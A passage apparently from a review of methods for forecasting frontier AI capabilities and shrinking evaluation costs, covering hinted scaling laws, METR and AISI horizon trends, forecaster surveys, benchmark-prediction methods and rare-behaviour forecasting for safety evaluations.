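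Training the small models takes little compute compared with training the large one. The nine smallest Delphi models together used less than 0.2% of the compute of the largest. Searching for good hyperparameters on small models is also practical, because compute grows with the square of model size if data grows in proportion. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that a run with one billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. On that basis, 256 runs at each of their four smallest sizes would use about a third of the compute of a single run with one billion parameters. But forecasts can be much less accurate without repeated runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained 20 extra models, mostly repeats of existing ones, and when they used only the original run at each size, the average error of logit mixing rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

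Some methods reduce the number of evaluations needed. Zhang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that selects the models whose results should be most useful for estimating the curve. It recovered nearly the same curves at about 20% of the evaluation cost, and at 5% on two of the benchmarks. Hints can also help a developer rank weak models with fewer attempts. With truncation, one hinted attempt per problem ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME about as well as five ordinary attempts, but this method does not estimate the models' scores.

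The costs would be much higher for agents. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000. If an attempt by a small model cost a tenth as much, ten attempts at each of eleven hint levels would cost $33,000 to $55,000 per small model for that exercise alone.

### From mathematics to dangerous capabilities

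The evidence for hinted forecasts comes from very few large models. In the main results, the average of masking and truncation beat the ordinary law in 17 of 19 comparisons, but these were repeated forecasts of the same five targets. Delphi is the only set of models built for this purpose with a single training recipe. The median error of 4.3 points doesn't show how large the worst underestimates are, and five targets are far too few to estimate how often a forecast would be 20 points too low. The number of test questions such a forecast could replace also depends on the noise in the test.

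Maths problems also suit this method unusually well, because they have definite answers that software can check, and someone can write out a full solution and reveal it bit by bit. A partial solution is much harder to define when the test is whether a model can help a novice through a laboratory procedure, because success depends partly on the novice. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try their method on safety tests or agents. For agents, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there.

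That might work, but only if the hints reveal differences in the ability the forecaster cares about. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints are useless if a model's hinted score depends only on its unhinted score. For example, if the evaluator gives away the answers to a random 30% of the questions, every model that would otherwise score zero scores 30%, and the forecaster can't tell which is closer to succeeding without hints. Replaying an attack could also mislead the forecaster, because a model might be good at finishing an intrusion that someone else began but unable to find a way in itself. Its hinted scores could then make it look closer to succeeding without hints than it is.

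Small forecast errors also matter more on long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps, each with the same chance of success, and cannot recover from a mistake. If its chance of success at each step is 98%, it completes the task 36% of the time. If the chance is 99%, it completes the task 61% of the time. A forecast that is off by one percentage point for each step would therefore be off by about 25 points for the task. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the forecaster then also has to predict how well the next model will recover.

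## How well do past trends predict the next models?

Most of the methods above need small models trained with the same recipe as the large one, and only the developer has those. Outsiders, and developers trying to predict their rivals' next models, have to extrapolate from past releases.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. The study came out in February 2025 from a group working with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each method starts from a single number x, either the model's training compute (on a logarithmic scale) or its release date. A one-step method puts this number straight into a sigmoid:

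score = σ(ax + b)

A two-step method uses a straight line to predict some general measure of capability, z, and then converts z into a benchmark score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two general measures of capability. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The researchers used each of two inputs in three ways (directly, through Elo and through PC-1), which gave six methods.

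Predicting general capability (z) first helps because few models have held the record on a new benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to record-setting models, but they could fit the sigmoid to weak models too, by assuming that all models follow the same relation between general capability and score.

To test the methods, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks and calculated the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. The errors for record-setting models, in percentage points, were:

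| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted well here, although it is a poor guide to any particular model. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, good and bad, release date had the largest error of the four measures, 14.6 points. Companies often release weak models, but the best available model improves fairly steadily.

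An error of 8 or 9 points would be good for a forecast made a year ahead, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, and each contained few record-setting models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

PC-1 requires a full set of benchmark results, which many frontier models lack, so Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts. They made a low-elicitation forecast from 17 models that they ran with the same simple agent software, and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software and 62% with the best public software. In the low-elicitation forecast, models reach a score of 90% almost two years later than in the high-elicitation one.

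At about the same time, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The benchmarks included Cybench, which consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench, on which a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low elicitation | Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Median survey answer | Best score at end of 2025 |
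|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts around December 2026. An agent did so at least a year earlier, although its score covers only five of the seven tasks.

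The overestimate may be partly due to the sigmoid, which Pimpale and colleagues allowed to rise to 100%. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the SWE-bench problems. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be underestimates, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They thought this new way of using computing power might speed up progress.

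Many of the people in the survey had seen the results of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and their median answer for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. On the other two benchmarks they made about the same mistakes as the statistical forecast. They also predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the result was 40.7%. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the median answer was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

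### Noise, a wrong rate and a change of rate

A trend forecast can be wrong for three reasons, and how much each one matters depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose the best model's score on a test has been rising by 10 points a year, with individual models scattered about 3 points above or below the trend line. This noise makes a forecast about 3 points wrong, whether it is for one month ahead or two years ahead.

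Now suppose the forecaster has misjudged the rate, which has really been 12 points a year all along. This adds 2 points of error after one year and 4 after two. More data on past models would reduce this error.

A forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster has measured the past trend exactly. Suppose scores have been rising by 10 points a year, and six months after the forecast a new training method doubles the rate to 20. The forecast is accurate for those six months, but it is 5 points too low after one year and 15 points too low after two. More data on past models would not have prevented this error.

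These errors are hard to tell apart as they happen. A model that scores 5 points above the trend line may be a lucky exception, evidence that the line was always too flat, or the start of faster progress.

### How fast does the time horizon double?

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

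In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks and published three doubling times. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. Extending each trend from there by one year gives three very different forecasts:

| Models used in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
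| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The three forecasts use METR's published doubling times, with yearly growth calculated as 2^(365/doubling time in days). The starting value is uncertain, since METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, but changing it would multiply all three forecasts by the same factor. The fivefold gap between the 19-hour and 93-hour forecasts therefore comes only from the choice of start date.

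Any start date for a trend line involves a tradeoff. An early date gives more models and less noise, but it includes years in which companies trained models differently. A later date describes current methods better but leaves only a handful of models, so any one of them can change the slope.

The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth in a year, compared with 6.9-fold on the new tasks. Although the models had not changed, the new tasks lowered the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

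In March 2026, after publishing this table, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The correction seems to have had little effect on the longer trends. Poleg, whose website Old/New charts METR's results file, gives later figures of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

Future results may not show which start date was best. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts in the table are above 16 hours.

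### Two revisions in six months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a similar horizon for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a small test system, but requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend.

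AISI did not present its curve as a prediction, and in May it could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. But anyone who had planned the following year's tests around the November figure would have needed a new plan by spring.

AISI also could not measure precisely how far above the trend the models were. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Both models were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit AISI keeps so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The trend therefore describes models under this limit, and an attacker with money for more tokens could accomplish more with the same models.

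AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. A trend that counts each model once, at its release, leaves out improvements in later versions.

### Human forecasters

People can consider information that isn't in the test scores, such as a promising new training method. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) for predictions on many subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. One question was whether AI would reach gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and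 three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group median did better than a rule that extended the current trend. This only weakly supports extrapolating AI scores, because the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, and many concerned things that change slowly.

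Later surveys have also tended to underestimate progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

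The error may be less than the apparent five years, because the benchmark's problems change every few months and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. A reader's comment under the post says the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that none of them had solved. With 15 problems and a true success rate of one in three, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 12 points. The forecast was 19 points too low, and part of that could easily be noise.

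In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AISI calculates from METR's results that this horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 6 by the end of December, so the forecasters apparently expected a slowdown.

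A developer worried about a capability threshold needs a forecast of when a model will cross it, but there is even less evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI concludes that the respondents had underestimated how much models could help non-experts create such weapons. Changes in risk levels are harder to predict than scores because they also depend on how a company interprets its own evaluations.

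### A steadier trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

Six reasoning models set records in Epoch AI's published scores between September 2024 and August 2025, ending with GPT-5. A straight line fitted to those six scores rises by 14 points a year and would have predicted the scores of the seven record-setting models after GPT-5 to within 2.3 points. For example, it predicts a best score of 162.0 for 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

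This check makes forecasting look slightly easier than it was. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when new results arrive, so the figures available in August 2025 would have been slightly different. The forecaster would also have had to decide that the trend began in September 2024. Someone extrapolating in April 2024 from the slower progress up to then, about 8 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate, would have predicted a best score of about 145 for June 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that level in March 2025, more than fourteen months early.

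The index is steady partly because it averages over many skills, and a dangerous skill may not follow the average. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the index in April 2026, slightly below the 160.2 that the line predicts for its release date. But it was one of the two models that broke AISI's cyber trend, which a developer watching only the index would not have noticed.

Forecasters have also looked for curves that capture a speed-up better than a straight line does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to older data and scored them on later releases, mainly those of the following six months. It used four measures of progress, with METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale. On three of the measures, the best method was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. But several curves that bend steadily upward also did well,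 so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. Some of these curves give enormously different forecasts a few years out, and one reaches infinity on a definite date.

The pair of lines also depends on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before there were any.

The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that skills harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way. A forecaster therefore can't assume that laboratory skills improve as fast as scores on a coding benchmark.

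### What the published intervals cover

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and runs and refitting the trend, so the interval accounts for noise and for errors in the rate that come from the choice of tasks. But every fit assumes steady growth since 2023. The estimate for models since 2024, 89 days, falls outside the interval, and METR gives no interval for that estimate.

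AISI checked its February estimate of the doubling time by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single earlier model had distorted the trend, but the check could not show whether the next two models would follow it.

The intervals in Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are much wider. The 95% interval for the date when agents would match experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. It contained the correct date, but it is too wide to help anyone schedule a test. Most of its width also covers late arrival dates, while a safety team needs to know how early a capability might come.

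Respondents to the AI Digest survey could give 80% intervals for their forecasts. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. However, each percentage is the share of respondents who were right about a single result, and people who share a view of AI progress tend to be wrong together. Five benchmarks in one year are therefore too few to show how often such intervals would fail.

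To allow for a change in the growth rate, a forecaster has to guess how likely one is. Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours and the horizon doubles every 4 months, so the forecast for next year is 40 hours. If the doubling time immediately fell to 2 months, the horizon would instead reach 320 hours. A forecaster who gives this a 10% chance, and wants an upper limit that the real value will exceed only 5% of the time, has to set the limit at about 320 hours, while one who gives it no chance might set the limit at 60 or 80 hours.

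Past data give little basis for guessing whether the trend will speed up again. Epoch AI dates one large speed-up in its index to April 2024, but the data go back only to the end of 2021. The method it describes for detecting speed-ups tests for a single break in the trend, so it would not have identified a second one.

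## How much can a small evaluation tell about the results of a large one?

Once a model exists, its developer can use a short test, as well as scaling laws and trends, to predict how the model would do on a longer test. Most methods of predicting from a short test also need stored results from earlier models to show which scores tend to rise together and which questions best separate strong models from weak ones.

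### Predicting some benchmarks from others

Companies now often publish scores on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and many of these scores are correlated. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores in a table of 84 models by 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells had a score. The paper's program, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores, a task statisticians call matrix completion.

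BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. This spreads out scores near the top and bottom of the scale. The program then rescales every benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and predicts each missing cell with this formula:

prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

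The offsets are how far the model and the benchmark lie from the overall average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The program fits all four to the known scores.

Suppose a new model's known scores are one standard deviation above average, and the missing benchmark has a typical score of 30%, or −0.85 after conversion. If one standard deviation on that benchmark is 1 unit, the model's predicted score is about 0.15, which converts back to 54%. The last two terms raise or lower this prediction if the model is unusually good or bad at that kind of benchmark.

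Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of these correction terms, and two predicted hidden scores best. The strongest pattern in the completed table was general capability, which raised scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separated kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, was among the five furthest toward the search and mathematics end, so a forecast based on general capability alone could misjudge scores on it. The two patterns explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the table that had no gaps, but those parts were small, and one covered 13 benchmarks and only six models.

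To measure BenchPress's accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from everything else, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. They then searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the others and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five gave 4.55. They chose both sets using the same table on which they measured the errors, so these two figures probably understate the error slightly.

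A stricter test used 27 newly released models. BenchPress based its predictions for each model on five of that model's scores and a table from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points.

That is close to the noise in the published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of one test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that different testing software can move a score by more than 5. Such accuracy is good enough for comparing a model with its competitors. If differences of up to five points are ignored, the completed table puts 92.1% of model pairs in the right order.

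The median error is less reassuring for a safety team, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos used medians to keep a few large misses from dominating the result. BenchPress also gives a 90% prediction interval for each score, which is more useful to such a team. But even if the intervals are well calibrated, a developer that ran five of the 133 benchmarks and predicted the other 128 should expect about 13 scores to fall outside their intervals.

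### Choosing the most informative questions

BenchPress predicts scores on whole benchmarks. A developer that has earlier models' answers to individual questions can also run fewer questions within a benchmark. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score accurately on MMLU, a knowledge test with about 14,000 questions.

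Their method draws on item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. In its standard form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = σ(α(θ − δ))

where σ is the sigmoid from earlier sections, θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1. On a question of difficulty 2, its chance is 12% if α is 2 and 38% if α is 0.5.

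In the same theory, the amount an answer reveals about the model's ability is α²p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. If the model has a 95% chance of success, the answer reveals about a fifth as much, because the result is easy to predict. An adaptive test therefore updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer and uses it to pick the next question that should reveal the most.

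Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used this idea to predict a model's scores on tasks it had not attempted. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in a dataset called WILD. They described each model by a general ability and several narrower ones, estimated the difficulty of the questions from the answers of 55 models, and tested the method on the other ten. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models.

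From 16 of a test model's answers, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. For comparison, if a model's true score on a single task were 50%, estimating that score from 16 random questions would give an average error of about 10 points.

Asking 128 questions instead of 16 only brought the error below 6 points. Part of the remaining error is noise in the scores the method had to predict, because each score came from just 128 questions. The rest probably comes from skills specific to one task, which questions from other tasks don't measure.

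Questions also differ greatly in cost. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question about errors in tables cost 60 times as much to run on OpenAI's GPT-4o as one about world religions. When they picked questions by the ratio of expected information to expected tokens, the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error fell by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. Even at Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, this saves only about $6 per model. That matters to a developer testing thousands of intermediate versions of a model, but hardly affects the cost of a final safety evaluation.

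The 16-question test also required a large one-time collection of about 7 million answers from the 65 models first. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that might avoid this, because it can use stored answers even if the earlier models did not all answer the same questions.

Krumdick and colleagues chose their ten test models at random, so these were typically no stronger than the other 55. They also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, although a preliminary check suggested that the results would carry over to them. A developer whose new model is better than all the old ones needs to know how well a small evaluation predicts a large one's results in that case.

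### Models stronger than their predecessors

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could see a model's answers to only 50 questions and had to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. In one experiment, the researchers chose the models to learn from and the models to predict at random. In another, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the top 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

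| Method, using 50 questions | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| GP-IRT, based on item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression is fitted to predict a model's full score from its answers to the 50 questions. It works very well for models similar to those it was fitted on but poorly for stronger ones, probably because the fitting data included no high scores, which pulls its estimates down. Adding questions barely helps the regression. With 200 questions, its error for stronger models was still 11.1 points, while the random sample's had fallen to 2.0. In a safety evaluation, this bias could make the most capable models appear average.

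Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that did better than the random sample on average for stronger models, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses earlier models only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model answers 60% of a sample of 50 correctly. A regression on earlier models' answers predicts that it should get 66% on the sample and 62% on the other 950. The sample therefore appears 4 points easier than the rest. Since 95% of the questions weren't sampled, AIPW lowers the estimate to 60 − 0.95 × 4 = 56.2%. If the regression were 10 points too high on every question, both predictions would be too high by the same amount, and the correction wouldn't change.

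This protects AIPW from the regression's worst mistakes but also limits how much it can improve on the random sample. For stronger models, AIPW's error was 12.6% lower than the random sample's with 50 questions, but only 2.3% lower with 200.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also write that a random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many questions. Their averages are consistent with this for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 gave 4.0, but not for similar models, where 100 random questions gave 3.3 points and the regression with 50 gave 2.9.

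*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar experiment on seven datasets. The plain random average again beat every method except AIPW, and its confidence intervals overlapped with AIPW's on all four measures of accuracy.

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind replied with *BayesAME*, a method that groups questions together if each earlier model had the same result on all of them. They assume that a new model will perform similarly on groups where the earlier models performed similarly, and the method updates this expectation after each answer. It then picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the final score. If the earlier results are too coarse to tell many questions apart, it picks at random.

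To test their method on stronger models, Cordero Encinar and colleagues set aside the ten best models on each benchmark, discarded the next 20% to create a gap, and trained the method on the rest. They report that it consistently beat the random average, and by a wider margin when it had more earlier models to learn from. It also did better when it used the probability a model assigned to the correct answer rather than only whether the model answered correctly. A developer can get these probabilities for its own model, but outside evaluators often can't.

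The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had already found one method that beats averaging scores on randomly chosen questions. Cordero Encinar and colleagues add good evidence that choosing questions carefully can help further when many earlier results are available. Neither group tested agents, which account for most evaluation spending.

BenchPress seems to be an exception, since its median error hardly rose for newly released models, but a developer would need to see its errors for record-setting models separately before relying on it at the frontier. New models are not always stronger, because companies also release small, cheap ones. A median can also stay low while the predictions for a few record-setting models are badly wrong.

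### Predicting expensive tests from cheap ones

Such methods would save the most if they could predict the result of a human uplift trial, but Vaccaro and colleagues found too few uplift ratios to base predictions on. BenchPress keeps a benchmark only if at least eight models have a score on it, and no task in the Vaccaro survey has uplift ratios for close to that many models.

METR's time horizon is a better candidate because METR has published it for many models, but a small error in estimating capability becomes a large error in hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, while the time horizon has doubled every 89 to 131 days, depending on the start date. A doubling therefore corresponds to roughly 3.4 to 5 index points, and misjudging a model's general capability by 5 points would make its predicted horizon two to three times too long or too short. The prediction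 would also be hard to check for the newest models, because METR's current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Stopping agent runs early

Choosing fewer tasks doesn't lower the cost of running each one, which can be several dollars for an agent. EarlyEval, the method developed by Shi and colleagues, lowers that cost by ending a run once its outcome looks settled. In one of their examples, an agent took 45 steps to fix a program that returned file paths in the wrong format. It made its only change to the program's code at step 23 and spent the remaining steps on further testing. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result at roughly half the cost.

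EarlyEval uses two classifiers, programs trained on other agents' past runs on the same benchmark to recognise runs heading for success or failure. Their inputs include how often the agent has repeated an action, what error messages it has received and, where a reference solution exists, how much of the agent's work overlaps with it. After every step, each classifier gives a confidence, and the run ends if either confidence passes a threshold the evaluator set in advance.

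Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks. They trained its classifiers on all agents except one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every agent. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and predicted their outcomes correctly 95% of the time. With 500 tasks, that means about 175 stopped runs and nine wrong predictions per agent. Runs wrongly predicted to succeed partly offset those wrongly predicted to fail, so an agent's measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Three of the 16 agents moved in the ranking, by one place each.

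The method saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, or a little over $200 on a $715 pass. On the other two benchmarks, TerminalBench and Toolathlon, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps. On those two, 89% to 97% of its predictions were correct, and success rates were off by up to about two points on average.

These results are for agents absent from the training data, but such an agent may still be weaker than some of those in the data, or may use the same language model as one of them and differ only in its software. A much stronger agent could recover from situations in which all earlier agents failed, and the failure classifier might end its run before it recovered.

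In a safety evaluation, a developer could reduce this danger by switching off the failure classifier. The success classifier's mistakes can only make a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error. But the developer would then save nothing on failed runs, which accounted for most of AutoformBench's cost.

### Ranking models that score near zero

A developer choosing between two training methods may only need to know which method produces the better small model. That is hard to measure if both models nearly always fail. Suppose one model would solve 0.5% of AIME problems and the other 1%. If each model attempts the 60 problems from two years of the competition once, there is a 41% chance that both score zero.

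Hints, described earlier as a way to forecast the scores of larger models, can reveal the difference. If giving the two models part of the solution raises their solve rates to 20% and 30%, they should solve about 12 and 18 of the 60 problems, and the better model will usually score higher. This works only if hints widen the gaps between models without changing their order, as they mostly did in the experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues.

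They measured the improvement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With one attempt per problem, hints raised it by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without ties, an increase of 0.33 means about one more pair in six is in the right order.

### From a few queries to many

A small test can also miss a danger because people will use the model far more often than evaluators do. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 100,000, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of revealing it. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

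In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. The evaluator can estimate this by sending the same query many times, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest probability rises as the number of queries increases.

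Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For the most dangerous queries, this score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a roughly constant proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again, to 2.67, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460. Another reduction by a third gives the worst of 100,000 a probability of about 1 in 60. An evaluator who had seen no harmful answer in 1,000 queries could therefore still predict that a larger set will include a query that produces one fairly reliably. This example uses only two points, but Jones and colleagues fit a line to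 the ten highest scores in the small test.

They tried this on four Claude models, with computer-generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000.

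The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, 72% of which were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

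Jones and colleagues take both the small sample and the large one from the same model, so they avoid the problem of stronger models. But they have to assume that later queries resemble the test queries. That assumption would not hold for attackers who learn from their failures, and the experiments did not include such attackers.

Evaluators face a similar problem when a model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose its chance of success is 5% per attempt. It will fail five attempts in a row 77% of the time, and an evaluator who relies only on those attempts will conclude that it can't do the task. But given 60 attempts, the model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

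*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reduces this error by estimating how success rates are spread across all the tasks in a benchmark. It describes the spread with a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1, or with a mixture of several beta distributions. For example, if many tasks have one or two successes in five attempts, some of the tasks with no successes probably have a low success rate rather than a rate of zero.

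Tironi and colleagues used five attempts per task to predict results for up to 60 attempts, including the chance that all 60 succeed. The average error was 4.8 points on one collection of competition mathematics, 6.6 on another and 1.4 on a set of 3,600 science questions. Treating the observed success rates as the true rates gave errors of 13 to 15 points. Their method typically needed 15 attempts per task to get within 3 points, while the simple method needed 35. But their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide for a benchmark with 30 tasks and five attempts at each, partly because so few tasks provide little information about other tasks of the same kind.

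## How do forecast error and measurement error combine?

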